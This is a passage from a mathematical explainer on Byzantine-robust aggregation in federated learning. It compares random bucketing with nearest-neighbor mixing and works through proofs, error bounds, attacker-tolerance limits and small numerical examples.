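A random shuffle is just as likely to put $a_1$ in the second bucket and $b_1$ in the first. That swap reverses the sign of the cross term and leaves its size unchanged, so the cross terms are zero on average. The s squared distances remain, each with expected value ρ², and

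$$\mathbb E\,\|y_i-y_j\|^2=\frac{1}{s^2}\cdot s\rho^2=\frac{\rho^2}{s}.$$

Among the example's eight honest clients, 16 of the 28 pairs have opposite values, at a squared distance of 4. The average squared distance over all pairs is therefore 2.29, compared with 0.76 between two clean buckets of three.

The expectation in the lemma of Karimireddy and colleagues is over both the noise in the honest updates and the server's shuffle. The swapping argument uses only the shuffle, so it holds for any fixed list of honest updates, even if they are not independent. For a fixed list, ρ² can be the average squared distance over pairs of honest updates. When there are many clients, a single client with very unusual data raises this average only a little.

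But the lemma promises nothing about an individual shuffle. If three +1s land in one bucket and three −1s in another, the two averages are as far apart as the updates were. (A smaller last bucket is also noisier than the rest, so the proof below assumes that s divides n.)

### The guarantee for the geometric median

The proof bounds the expected value of D², where D is the distance from the honest mean $\bar x$ to y*, the geometric median of the bucket averages. It combines a count of the buckets, the earlier triangle-inequality argument for the geometric median, and the shuffle. V denotes the variance of the honest updates.

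Each attacker is in exactly one bucket, so at most f of the m buckets are contaminated. Since f = δn and n = sm, this is at most a share sδ of them. Suppose the server keeps s small enough that sδ ≤ δ_max, where δ_max = ½ − ν for some ν between 0 and ½. If g buckets are clean and b are contaminated, then

$$g-b\;\ge\;2\nu m.$$

The triangle-inequality argument works for bucket averages just as it did for single updates. Moving from $\bar x$ to y* shortens the distance to each contaminated average by at most D, and adds at least $D-2\|y_i-\bar x\|$ for each clean one. The total distance cannot grow, because y* minimises it, and so

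$$(g-b)D\;\le\;2\sum_{\text{clean}}\|y_i-\bar x\|.$$

The values in the contaminated buckets no longer appear, so it makes no difference what the attackers send. They may even know the shuffle in advance, as long as it does not affect which clients are Byzantine.

Now square both sides. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of g terms is at most g times the sum of their squares. Together with g ≤ m and the bound on g − b, this gives

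$$D^2\;\le\;\frac{4g}{(g-b)^2}\sum_{\text{clean}}\|y_i-\bar x\|^2\;\le\;\frac{1}{\nu^2m}\sum_{\text{clean}}\|y_i-\bar x\|^2.$$

The last ingredient is the distance from a clean bucket's average to the honest mean. The honest deviations sum to zero, so the inner product of two different ones, drawn at random, is zero or negative on average. The cross terms therefore cannot increase the expected square, which is at most V/s. There are at most m clean buckets, and V is at most ρ²/2 in expectation, so

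$$\mathbb E\,D^2\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb E\,V}{\nu^2 s}\;\le\;\frac{\rho^2}{2\nu^2 s}.$$

The bound shrinks as s grows, so the server should make the buckets as large as the condition sδ ≤ δ_max allows, namely s = ⌊δ_max/δ⌋. Rounding down loses less than half of δ_max/δ, so 1/s is at most 2δ/δ_max, and

$$\mathbb E\,D^2\;\le\;\frac{1}{\nu^2\left(\frac12-\nu\right)}\,\delta\rho^2.$$

This is the definition of an agnostic robust aggregator, with the fraction as the constant c. Karimireddy and colleagues write ν instead of ν² in this constant because the last line of their proof drops a factor. The correction doesn't change the order of the bound in δ, but it matters when ν is small, which means the server allows almost half of the buckets to be contaminated.

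If 10 of 1,000 clients are Byzantine and there are no buckets, ν is 0.49 and the bound V/(ν²s) is about 4.2 times the honest variance. With buckets of ten, at most 10 of the 100 averages are contaminated, so ν is 0.4 and the bound falls to 0.625 times the honest variance. Making the buckets so large that the contaminated share could be just below one half would loosen the bound, because ν² would be close to zero. The constant c is smallest at ν = 1/3, where at most a sixth of the buckets are contaminated and c = 54.

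With no attackers, the server can put all the updates in one bucket and return their exact average, which the medians and Krum cannot do on their own.

The bound is too loose to be useful for small groups. In the nine-client example, the bound on the squared error is 12, while the average squared error was actually 0.11 against the copying attacker and 0.24 against the attacker that sent a million.

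### Krum and the coordinate-wise median

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for Krum, but only if fewer than a quarter of the buckets are contaminated. With δ_max = ¼ − ν, the constant is

$$c=\frac{4}{3\nu\left(\frac14-\nu\right)},$$

which is about 85 at best.

Krum is harder to analyse because it chooses a bucket after comparing the values. The variance lemma applies to a bucket fixed in advance, and the one Krum chooses might be unusual. Suppose each of m clean averages is usually 0 but has a 1/m chance of being far away. Each has a small variance, but there is at least a 63% chance that one or more of them is far from 0, at a squared distance of about m times that variance. A proof that allowed for Krum choosing the worst clean bucket would therefore give a bound that is weaker by a factor of m. Karimireddy and colleagues say the original analysis of Krum overlooked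 this problem.

They avoid the extra factor by comparing total squared distances over three quarters of the buckets, which leads to the limit of one quarter. This limit comes from the proof rather than from Krum, since the coefficient that Allouah and colleagues later proved for a close variant holds for any minority of attackers. Krum also has a practical problem when there are very few buckets. With three buckets, one of them contaminated, the original Krum score would sum the distances to 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbors.

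The original result for the coordinate-wise median, like the one for the geometric median, holds for any contaminated share below one half, but its constant is d times larger, where d is the number of model parameters. This makes the guarantee a million times weaker for a network with a million parameters.

The factor of d comes from a loose step in the proof. In each coordinate, the proof bounds the squared distance between bucket averages by ρ²/s, which is already the bound for the whole vector. It then adds up these d bounds. Allouah and colleagues later used a coordinate-by-coordinate argument for the median without buckets that avoids this step. Applied to bucket averages, their argument gives the coordinate-wise median the same constant c as the geometric median, with no factor of d.

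### Adding momentum

Bucketing reduces the error of a single round. To get a guarantee for training, Karimireddy and colleagues combine it with worker momentum. Client i sends

$$m_i^t=\beta\,m_i^{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,g_i^t$$

instead of its latest gradient $g_i^t$. The number β is between 0 and 1, and the momentum vector averages over roughly 1/(1 − β) recent gradients. The server shuffles these vectors into buckets, applies the robust rule and moves the model.

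Suppose that the clients' losses have smoothness constant K, the noise within each client has variance at most σ², and heterogeneity is at most G². Let Δ again be the initial gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible one. For a suitable step size and β, and any agnostic robust aggregator with constant c, the expected squared honest gradient, averaged over T rounds, is at most of order

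$$c\,\delta G^2+\sigma\sqrt{\frac{K\Delta}{T}\left(c\,\delta+\frac1n\right)}+\frac{K\Delta}{T}.$$

The second and third terms vanish as training goes on, leaving the first, which for constant c has the same order as the lower bound for any algorithm. If there are no attackers, the first term is zero and the second becomes $\sigma\sqrt{K\Delta/(Tn)}$, the usual rate for training with plain averaging. In that case, adding clients reduces the noise.

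Momentum is a running average of a client's gradients, and it cancels much of their noise because the noise is independent from round to round. With β = 0.9, the noise variance eventually falls to about one nineteenth of σ². Momentum does not remove the differences between clients' data. In the nine-client example, a client that sends +1 in every round also has a momentum of +1.

Bucketing reduces the differences between clients' gradients because it averages over clients rather than rounds. It also reduces the noise within a round, but the proof still needs momentum. Without it, the error bound would keep a term of order cδσ² however long training lasts, because attackers can exploit noise repeatedly.

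In the A Little Is Enough attack, for example, the Byzantine clients estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest updates and send the mean minus a small multiple of the standard deviation. Karimireddy and colleagues used a multiple of about 0.25 in their experiments. A shift that small is well within the normal variation of honest updates, so the server is unlikely to detect it in any one round. The shift accumulates over many rounds because it always points the same way, while the noise in honest updates changes direction each time and cancels out.

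Momentum reduces the noise in the honest vectors, so an attacker can hide only a smaller shift. With β = 0.9 and identical data, the standard deviation falls to about 23% of its original value, and a shift of 0.25 standard deviations shrinks in proportion. When clients hold different data, an attacker can still hide in the differences between them. Karimireddy and colleagues found that momentum alone was not enough against such attacks, and that adding bucketing helped.

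Momentum introduces its own error because it uses old gradients, which were computed on earlier versions of the model. The proof controls this error by setting 1 − β to 8K times the step size. With smaller steps, the server can average over more rounds because the model changes less between rounds.

The theorem concerns an expected value, which with bucketing is also taken over the random shuffle. Allouah and colleagues object that this randomness would remain even if every client computed its exact gradient. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, prove a stronger version for the same momentum method, whose bound holds with high probability for a single training run. The remaining error is still of order cδG², up to logarithmic factors, and the bound grows only logarithmically as the allowed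 failure probability shrinks.

Their proof assumes that extreme gradient noise is very rare, and it requires a robust rule whose error bound holds for every input. Bucketing satisfies its bound only on average over shuffles, so this theorem does not cover it. The expected-value theorem still limits the risk in a single run, but much more weakly. By Markov's inequality, the average squared gradient exceeds ten times the bound with probability at most 10%, and a thousand times the bound with probability at most 0.1%.

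## How many attackers can be tolerated after bucketing?

An attacker controls the average of its bucket, just as a single attacker controls the plain average of all updates. If a bucket holds two updates and the honest one is +1, the attacker can make the average 100 by sending 199. An attacker that doesn't know who shares its bucket can't hit a target exactly, but it can still move the average far off by sending a huge value, such as a million. Either way, the server also loses the honest updates in that bucket.

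### The effective attacker share

The f attackers can contaminate at most f of the ⌈n/s⌉ buckets. The effective attacker share, meaning the fraction of contaminated vectors among those that reach the robust rule, is therefore at most

$$\frac{f}{\lceil n/s\rceil}\;\le\;s\delta.$$

A rule's breakdown point is the attacker share at which its error can become unboundedly large. For both medians this is one half. After bucketing, they work only if fewer than half of the buckets are contaminated, so protection in every possible partition requires sδ < 1/2, and the breakdown point falls to 1/(2s). This is a quarter for buckets of two, the case Wang and colleagues give, a sixth for buckets of three and an eighth for buckets of four. The original guarantee for Krum with bucketing requires that fewer than a quarter of the buckets be contaminated, so with buckets of two it holds only if fewer than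 one client in eight is Byzantine.

Allouah and colleagues express the same limit as a cap on the bucket size, s ≤ ⌊n/(2f)⌋. This cap is slightly too high when 2f divides n exactly. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, the cap is 5, but buckets of five produce 20 averages, and 10 of them may be contaminated, so a median has no clean majority. The largest safe size is 4. If more than a quarter of the clients are Byzantine, the cap is 1 and bucketing only shuffles the inputs. This happens with six attackers among 17 clients, one of the settings in which Allouah and colleagues tested robust rules on handwritten digits.

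Counting contaminated buckets assumes that every attacker sends an extreme update. An attacker that copies an honest update does less harm, because the honest updates in its bucket dilute the copy. But a guarantee must also hold when every attacker sends an extreme update.

### Worst case and average

The worst case requires every attacker to land in a different bucket. When two attackers share one, they contaminate one bucket between them. A bucket of s clients is clean with probability

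$$\frac{\binom{n-f}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}.$$

With 25 clients, five of them Byzantine, and buckets of two, the server forms 12 pairs and leaves one client on its own. Both clients in a pair are honest with probability (20/25)(19/24), or about 63%, so on average 4.4 of the 12 pairs are contaminated. The single client is Byzantine with probability 0.2, which brings the expected number of contaminated buckets to 4.6 of 13, with a maximum of 5.

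| Clients | Byzantine | Bucket size | Buckets | Contaminated, at most | Contaminated, on average | Shuffles that reach the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 2 | 13 | 5 | 4.6 | 63% |
| 100 | 10 | 4 | 25 | 10 | 8.7 | 20% |
| 25 | 8 | 2 | 13 | 8 | 6.9 | 21% |

So the worst case is a real possibility in small groups, and with five attackers among 25 clients it is the most common outcome. The average is also close to the worst case in the second row, where 10% attackers become an effective share of 35% on average and 40% at most.

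The last row is a setting from *Byzantine-Robust Muon* by Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026). Muon is an optimizer that orthogonalises the momentum matrix before each step. They apply the geometric median to buckets of two and, in one sweep, raise the number of attackers to eight among 25. They point out that this no longer guarantees a majority of clean buckets. In 70% of shuffles there is no such majority, because the attackers contaminate seven or eight of the 13 buckets. Without buckets, the eight attackers would be a 32% minority. The attackers in that sweep sent a small negative multiple of the honest mean, which is far from the worst they could do, so the results show how training responds to a mild attack, not how many attackers the method can tolerate.

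Random shuffling helps more in a large federation, where the contaminated share of buckets is nearly always close to 1 − (1 − δ)^s. For pairs, this share reaches one half at δ ≈ 0.293 rather than 0.25. With 1,000 clients, 270 of them Byzantine, a shuffle into pairs contaminates about 234 of the 500 buckets on average, and half or more only about once in 10,000 shuffles. Among 25 clients, seven attackers are a similar share (28%), but they contaminate seven of the 13 buckets in a third of all shuffles.

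When attackers make up between 25% and 29% of clients, even the large federation is safe only if most buckets are clean in every round, which isn't guaranteed. Training may run for thousands of rounds, and in any round without that majority an attacker can move the model as far as it wants.

### Choosing the bucket size

The bucket size must stay below the limit, but the largest permitted size is usually a poor choice. A robust rule relies on a majority of clean buckets, and that majority shrinks as the number of contaminated buckets approaches half of the total.

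The earlier proof for the geometric median makes it possible to weigh this against the smaller variance. With g clean and b contaminated buckets, and V the variance of the honest updates, the expected squared error is at most $\frac{4}{s}\left(\frac{g}{g-b}\right)^2V$. If s divides n and all attackers land in different buckets, this becomes

$$\frac{4\,(1-s\delta)^2}{s\,(1-2s\delta)^2}\,V.$$

The s in the denominator comes from averaging and lowers the bound. But the factor (1 − 2sδ)² shrinks as s grows, which raises the bound, and it reaches zero at the breakdown point, where the bound becomes infinite.

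To find the best s, write u = sδ and treat it as continuous. The bound is then proportional to (1 − u)²/(u(1 − 2u)²), and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$2u^2-5u+1=0,\qquad u=\frac{5-\sqrt{17}}{4}\approx0.22.$$

The server should therefore aim for an effective attacker share of about 22%, well below the 50% limit. It can only approximate this share because the bucket size s must be a whole number. At a 22% share, the bound is about 35δV. The table gives the bound as a multiple of V.

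| Attacker share | Bound without buckets | Best bucket size | Bound at best size | Largest size below the limit | Bound at largest size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.08 | 22 | 0.35 | 49 | 53 |
| 5% | 4.46 | 4 | 1.78 | 9 | 13.4 |
| 10% | 5.06 | 2 | 3.56 | 4 | 9.0 |
| 20% | 7.11 | 1 | 7.11 | 2 | 18.0 |

With 1% attackers, bucketing improves the bound more than tenfold. With 20% it doesn't improve the bound at all. The changeover for pairs comes where

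$$\frac{(1-2\delta)^2}{2(1-4\delta)^2}=\frac{(1-\delta)^2}{(1-2\delta)^2},$$

which is at δ = (2 − √2)/4, or about 0.146. Above that share, pairs have a worse bound than no buckets, and larger buckets are worse still.

Using the actual number of contaminated buckets instead of the maximum lowers these figures but doesn't change their order. For 100 clients, 10 attackers and buckets of four, the bound averages about 5.2 over all shuffles instead of 9.0, which is still slightly above the 5.06 without buckets.

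These comparisons use upper bounds, which can rank methods differently from actual errors. In the nine-client example, the bound rises slightly, from 5.22 without buckets to 5.33 with buckets of three. A server that relied on the bound alone would therefore not use buckets, even though, as calculated earlier, they cut the median's average squared error from 1 to 0.24 or less.

Karimireddy and colleagues chose the bucket size by experiment. On handwritten digits split by class among 53 clients, with centered clipping as the robust rule, larger buckets converged faster, but they judged s = 2 good enough. Pairs also continued to work well as the share of attackers approached a quarter. But the attackers in these runs sent −0.1 times the honest mean, which does little more in a pair than roughly halve the honest partner's contribution, so the runs barely test the danger behind the limit of a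 quarter. They do support a small bucket size as a default, since pairs bring part of the benefit and reduce the tolerated share of attackers less than larger buckets do.

The trimmed mean gains nothing from buckets on this kind of worst-case analysis. Its proved coefficient, applied to the bucket averages and multiplied by their reduced variance V/s, gives

$$\frac{6\,\delta\,(1-s\delta)}{(1-2s\delta)^2}\,V,$$

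which only grows with s. (There is a further error because the mean of the clean buckets can differ from the honest mean.) The factor 1/s has disappeared because the trimmed mean's coefficient was already proportional to the attacker share, and bucketing multiplies that share by s.

Near the cap, the trimmed mean becomes the median. With 17 clients, two attackers and buckets of four, the server has five averages. Dropping the two largest and two smallest values in each coordinate leaves only the middle one. Allouah and colleagues report that the two rules were exactly equivalent after bucketing in their experiments with these numbers of clients and attackers.

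### Two objections to random grouping

Allouah and colleagues raise two objections to bucketing, and both concern what can happen in a single round.

The variance lemma holds only on average, and some partitions don't reduce heterogeneity at all. For any given shuffle, one can construct a set of updates such that every bucket receives s identical updates and different buckets receive different ones. Each bucket's average then equals the updates that went into it, so the averages vary as much as the original updates did. This can happen without an attacker and for any choice of s, except when there is a single bucket, which is plain averaging.

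The other objection is that bucketing can multiply the attackers' share by up to s. Together, these objections mean that in some rounds bucketing increases the fraction of hostile vectors without bringing the honest ones closer together. Allouah and colleagues call these rounds the attackers' best opportunity.

Mixing rarely fails completely. With nine honest clients, three of each of three kinds, only one partition in 280 puts each kind in its own bucket, and the chance soon becomes negligible as the number of clients grows. But partial failures are common. In the nine-client example with buckets of three, one partition in seven leaves the median at 1 when an attacker sends a huge number, and these partitions contribute 60% of the expected squared error of about 0.24.

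Allouah and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 with 17 clients, two of them attackers. At every step they divided the distance between the aggregate and the honest mean by the standard deviation of the honest updates. This ratio was larger and less stable with bucketing than with nearest-neighbor mixing. Some of that difference may be due to the bucket size. They used buckets of up to four updates, so two attackers could contaminate two of the five buckets, an effective share of 40%. Pairs would have been a better choice under the geometric-median bound, with at most two of nine buckets contaminated. The measurement is therefore good evidence against large buckets but weaker evidence against random grouping in general.

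### Does a fresh partition each round answer them?

The usual reply is that the server draws a new partition every round, so a bad draw affects one step and later draws compensate for it. Karimireddy and colleagues build this into their guarantee, which bounds an expected value over the shuffles, averaged over all of training. The reply holds only under several conditions.

Bucketing needs a majority of buckets to be free of attackers in every draw, or at least in every draw that actually occurs. Averaging over rounds can repair an error of limited size, but no number of good rounds can make up for an unbounded one. With eight attackers among 25 clients and buckets of two, most draws lack a clean majority and so allow an error of any size.

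It also needs small steps. Suppose the nine clients train their one-parameter model with buckets of three, and the attacker always sends a huge positive number. In each round the server subtracts η times the median from the model. The random part of the median has a standard deviation of about 0.35. If η = 1, the model's standard deviation from round to round is also about 0.35. If η = 0.1, the model in effect averages over many partitions, and its standard deviation falls to about 0.08.

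Even then, only the random part of the error averages out. A clean bucket's average is correct in expectation, but the median of all the buckets need not be. An attacker that always sends a huge positive number pushes the median toward the larger of the two clean averages. The median's mean over all partitions is then 0.34 instead of 0, so the model settles around x = −0.34 however small the steps are. Fresh partitions can remove about half of the expected squared error of 0.24, and the rest is a consistent bias. The final model is still much better than the one the median produces without buckets, which ends up at x = −1. Its average honest loss is 0.56 instead of 1. Against the copying attacker, fresh partitions remove about two thirds of a smaller error.

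Finally, the partition must be independent of who the attackers are. If a server filled its buckets in order of arrival, attackers could time their messages to land in different buckets every round. A predictable random number generator would have the same effect if an adversary could work out the partition before choosing which clients to corrupt. With 100 clients and buckets of four, ten attackers contaminate ten buckets in a fifth of random shuffles, but they would do so every time if they could choose their places.

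Attackers who see the partition before choosing their messages can't break the single-round bound for the geometric median, but they may weaken the cancellation between rounds by picking whichever message keeps the error pointing in a harmful direction. Malinovsky and colleagues tested an attacker that tries four candidate messages on the actual next partition and sends the one whose aggregate points most strongly against the honest mean. In most of their other experiments, the attackers fix their messages before the shuffle. In the nine-client example, seeing the partition wouldn't help an attacker that wants to push the median upward, because a huge positive number is its best message for every partition. With many parameters there is usually no single best message, so a server has good reason to draw the partition only after all the updates have arrived.

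## How does nearest-neighbor mixing work, and what does it guarantee?

Nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM), which Allouah and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups updates by distance, with no randomness. Bucketing groups them at random, so some rounds produce bad groupings, and each attacker can spoil a whole bucket. NNM's groups overlap, so the robust rule still receives n vectors.

The only setting is f, the number of Byzantine clients the server prepares for. In each round the server takes four steps.

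1. It measures the distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each update $x_i$, it finds the n − f nearest updates, counting $x_i$ itself.
3. It replaces $x_i$ with the average of that group.
4. It applies the robust rule to the n averages.

If $N_i$ is the group around $x_i$, its average is

$$y_i=\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j\in N_i}x_j.$$

These groups are much larger than buckets. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, each average covers 90 updates, whereas the best bucket size under the earlier bound was two. A group of n − f is the largest that can contain only honest updates. Any two groups of this size share at least n − 2f members, or 80 here, which keeps their averages close together.

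### From peer-to-peer learning to a server

The idea behind nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM) comes from peer-to-peer learning, which has no server. Each node trains its own copy of the model, exchanges vectors with the other nodes and has to combine what it receives. In an earlier method for this setting, nearest-neighbor averaging, each honest node averages the vectors closest to its own. The node can trust the vector it measures distances from because it computed that vector itself.

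According to Allouah and colleagues, the peer-to-peer method does not carry over directly to a server because the server has no vector of its own, and any update it picked as the centre might come from an attacker. NNM therefore forms a group around every update and averages each group. At least n − f of these averages have an honest centre, although the server doesn't know which ones.

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) describes NNM as a server emulating the peer-to-peer method. For each client, the server computes the average that the client would have computed as a peer. In a peer-to-peer network, the round would end there, because each honest node keeps its own result. The server needs a single vector, so it still has to apply a robust rule to the n results.

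### The average around any pivot

Allouah and colleagues begin their proof with one group, N, which contains the n − f updates nearest to an arbitrary vector μ, called the pivot. The average of N is $y_\mu$. S is again the honest group, with average $\bar x_S$.

N and S each contain n − f of the same n updates, so they can't differ much. Write A for the attackers' updates that are in N, and B for the honest updates that N leaves out. A and B have the same size, which is at most f. The members that N and S share cancel, and

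$$y_\mu-\bar x_S=\frac{1}{n-f}\left(\sum_{i\in A}(x_i-\mu)-\sum_{i\in B}(x_i-\mu)\right).$$

(Subtracting μ from every term changes nothing, because the two sums have equally many terms.) There are at most 2f terms in total, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|y_\mu-\bar x_S\|^2\le\frac{2f}{(n-f)^2}\left(\sum_{i\in A}\|x_i-\mu\|^2+\sum_{i\in B}\|x_i-\mu\|^2\right).$$

N contains the updates nearest to μ, so no attacker in A is farther from μ than any honest client in B. The sum over A is therefore no larger than the sum over B, which in turn is no larger than the sum over all honest clients. This gives the pivot bound:

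$$\|y_\mu-\bar x_S\|^2\le\frac{4f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\mu\|^2.$$

The right-hand side contains only honest updates and the pivot. An attacker can send any update, but that update enters the average only if it is closer to the pivot than an honest update it replaces.

The factor of 4 is the best possible for an arbitrary pivot. The input that limited MultiKrum shows this, with f honest clients at −1, the other honest clients at 0, and f attackers just below +1. If the pivot is at 0, the group includes all the attackers and excludes all the clients at −1. Its average is almost f/(n − f), while the honest mean is −f/(n − f). As the attackers approach +1, both sides of the pivot bound approach 4f²/(n − f)².

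### All honest pivots together

Now use each honest update in turn as the pivot, and average the n − f resulting bounds. The right-hand side becomes the average squared distance between two honest updates, counting each update's zero distance to itself. That average is exactly twice the honest variance V, so

$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|y_i-\bar x_S\|^2\le\frac{8f}{n-f}\,V.$$

The left-hand side measures how far the mixed honest vectors lie from the original honest mean. They can be far from it in two ways: they can be spread out, or their own mean $\bar y_S$ can be in the wrong place. The left-hand side is the sum of these two quantities:

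$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|y_i-\bar y_S\|^2}_{\text{variance after mixing}}+\underbrace{\|\bar y_S-\bar x_S\|^2}_{\text{squared bias}}\;\le\;\frac{8f}{n-f}\,V.$$

With one attacker among 100 clients (f = 1, n = 100), the factor 8f/(n − f) is about 0.08, so mixing removes at least about 92% of the variance among honest clients and adds a small bias. Unlike bucketing's variance lemma, this bound holds for every input in every round.

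### Adding the robust rule

Suppose the server applies an (f, κ)-robust rule to the mixed vectors and gets R. Let V′ be the variance after mixing and b the length of the bias. The rule's guarantee says that R is within $\sqrt{\kappa V'}$ of the mixed honest mean, and that mean is at distance b from the original one. By the triangle inequality and then Cauchy–Schwarz,

$$\|R-\bar x_S\|^2\le\left(\sqrt{\kappa}\sqrt{V'}+b\right)^2\le(\kappa+1)\left(V'+b^2\right).$$

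The previous inequality bounds V′ + b², so the combination of NNM and the rule has a robustness coefficient of

$$\kappa'\le\frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa+1).$$

The argument works for any group S of n − f clients, as the definition of κ requires, so it does not depend on which clients are honest.

For the medians and Krum, κ′ falls in proportion to f/n, whereas κ did not. With 100 clients and one attacker, mixing lowers the geometric median's proved coefficient from 4.08 to 0.41. The best bucketing bound at that attacker share was slightly lower, at 0.35, but it applied only to the expected error.

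With 10 attackers, NNM slightly raises the proved coefficient, from 5.06 to 5.39. NNM improves the geometric median's bound only when fewer than about 9% of clients are Byzantine. Above that share it worsens the bound, although it may still reduce the actual error.

The last part of the proof uses nothing about neighbors. Gaucher and colleagues therefore define a broader class of mixing steps. If a step reduces the sum of variance and squared bias to at most q times the original variance, any (f, κ)-robust rule applied afterwards has a coefficient of at most q(κ + 1). They obtain such steps by writing mixing as a correction to each update:

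$$y_i=x_i-F(x_i-x_1,\dots,x_i-x_n),$$

where F is a robust version of the sum of the differences, each weighted by 1/(n − f). If F drops the f longest differences, the result is NNM, with q = 8f/(n − f). A different robust sum, also taken from work on peer-to-peer networks, lowers q to 4f/(n − f).

The pivot bound also applies to a simpler procedure. The server can apply the robust rule first, use its output as a single pivot and return the average of the n − f updates nearest to it. The rule's output is within $\sqrt{\kappa V}$ of the honest mean, so its mean squared distance to the honest updates is at most (κ + 1)V. The final average has a coefficient of at most 4f(κ + 1)/(n − f), which is half of NNM's bound, and the server averages one group instead of n. The rule's output takes the place of the trusted vector in the peer-to-peer method, though it is only approximately right.

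### Why NNM still tolerates almost half the clients

Nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM) can let hostile updates into every average. With 100 clients and 10 attackers, an honest client's group of 90 may include all ten hostile updates. In bucketing, a bucket counted as hostile if it contained even one hostile update. By that standard, all 100 vectors that NNM produces could count as hostile.

Bucketing averages every update in a bucket, even a hostile one with a value of a million, but NNM excludes such an update from an honest client's group because enough honest updates are closer. Any hostile updates in the group are no farther from the client's own update than the honest ones they replace, and the factor 8f/(n − f) already accounts for the damage they can do.

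The robust rule's guarantee requires n − f inputs whose mean it should approximate, however they were produced, and the other f can be anything. After mixing, the averages around honest updates serve as those n − f inputs, and their distance from the original honest mean is bounded. Only the f averages around hostile updates can be arbitrary, because each hostile update belongs to its own group and an attacker can move that group's average anywhere by sending a huge value. The rule therefore receives f bad vectors out of n, the same share as before mixing, so any f below n/2 is still allowed.

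For example, when six of 17 clients are Byzantine, NNM still works with groups of 11, while bucketing can only shuffle the inputs. But the factor 8f/(n − f) is then 4.4, so the proved coefficient is several times worse than without mixing. The proof shows that the error remains bounded, but it shows no further benefit.

### The bias from mixing

When all clients are honest and the buckets are equal in size, the bucket averages have exactly the same mean as the original updates, but NNM does not preserve the mean. An update far from the others is left out of most groups, so mixing moves the vectors toward regions where updates are dense.

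Nearest-neighbor mixing can shrink an honest client's influence even when there is no attacker. Suppose nine honest clients train with a server that is set to tolerate one attacker (f = 1). Eight send 0, and one, which has rare data, sends 1. The group around each 0 consists of the eight zeros and averages 0. The group around the 1 includes seven zeros and averages 1/8. Mixing therefore lowers the mean of the nine vectors from 1/9 to 1/72, so the rare client loses seven eighths of its influence on the mean before the robust rule is applied.

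The aggregation rule can't remove the bias introduced by mixing, because it receives only the mixed vectors. Even if it returned the exact mean of the honest mixed vectors, its output would still differ from the mean of the original honest vectors by that bias. This bias accounts for the 1 in κ + 1, so the bound on κ′ is at least 8f/(n − f) however good the rule is.

The trimmed mean's coefficient is already of order f/n without nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM), and adding NNM worsens its guarantee at every attacker share. With 10 attackers in 100, the proved coefficient rises from 0.84 to 1.64. Allouah and colleagues still found that NNM improved the trimmed mean's accuracy in their experiments. They suspect that analyzing the average case instead of the worst case could explain the gain.

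### The nine clients again

In the nine-client example, where four honest clients send +1 and four send −1, each average in nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM) includes eight updates and leaves out one.

If the attacker copies +1, the group around each +1 contains all five +1s and three of the −1s, and averages 1/4. The group around each −1 contains all four −1s and four of the +1s, and averages 0. Five of the nine mixed vectors are 1/4, so the median is 1/4.

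An attacker can do more harm by sending a larger number that still stays in the groups of the clients at +1. Those clients are at distance 2 from the −1s, so an update just under 3 is slightly closer to them than a −1 is, and it replaces one −1 in each of their groups. Above 3, the attacker's update is the farthest from every honest client, so all eight honest groups leave it out.

| Attacker sends | Average around each +1 | Average around each −1 | Average around the attacker | Median | Squared error |
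|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Just under 3 | About 1/2 | 0 | About 1/2 | About 1/2 | About 1/4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | About 125,000 | 0 | 0 |

As the attacker's value a rises from 1 to 3, the median's error grows as (1 + a)/8, and then it drops to zero. Because the strongest attack is so close to a harmless one, an attacker has to know the honest updates well to use it, but Byzantine clients may know them exactly.

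The copying attack also shows the two parts of the error, squared bias and variance. Four of the honest mixed vectors are at 1/4 and four are at 0. Their mean is 1/8, so the squared bias is 1/64, and their variance is also 1/64. The total is 1/32, compared with an original variance of 1. When the attacker instead sends a value just under 3, the total is about 1/8.

The general bound is much looser here. With n = 9 and f = 1, the factor 8f/(n − f) equals 1, so the bound doesn't guarantee any reduction. For the median, mixing raises the proved coefficient from 5.22 to 6.22, even though it reduces the largest squared error an attacker can cause on these honest updates from 1 to about 1/4.

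Bucketing with buckets of three had nearly the same average squared error against its worst attacker, 0.24, but the squared error was 1 in one shuffle out of seven. With nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM), no attacker can push the squared error on these updates above 1/4 in any round.

But NNM's error doesn't cancel over time. If the clients train their one-parameter model while the attacker always stays just under the limit, the median is too high by about 1/2 in every round. The model settles near x = −0.5, where the average honest loss is 0.625. Bucketing with small steps ended at a loss of 0.56, because part of its error cancels between shuffles. If the server takes full steps (η = 1), the errors don't average out this way, and bucketing's average loss is about 0.62. In this example, NNM gives better protection within a round, while bucketing does slightly better over many small steps.

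### Guarantees for every training run

To get a guarantee for training, Allouah and colleagues put κ′ in the place of κ in their result for gradient descent. Suppose every honest client computes its gradient on its whole dataset. With smoothness constant K and initial gap Δ, the average squared honest gradient over T rounds is then at most

$$\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1)\,G^2+\frac{2K\Delta}{T}.$$

The published version has 32 instead of 8 and 4 instead of 2, for the reasons given earlier. If κ is bounded by a constant, the remaining error is of order (f/n)G², which is the lowest possible order. For the standard rules, bounding κ means keeping the attacker share clearly below one half.

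The gradients are deterministic and the mixing uses no random shuffle, so the bound holds in every run, whatever the attackers do and even if they know the whole procedure in advance. Allouah and colleagues present nearest-neighbor mixing (NNM) as the first method to match the lower bound in every run rather than in expectation. However, the trimmed mean already did so without mixing, and NNM extends the result to the medians and Krum.

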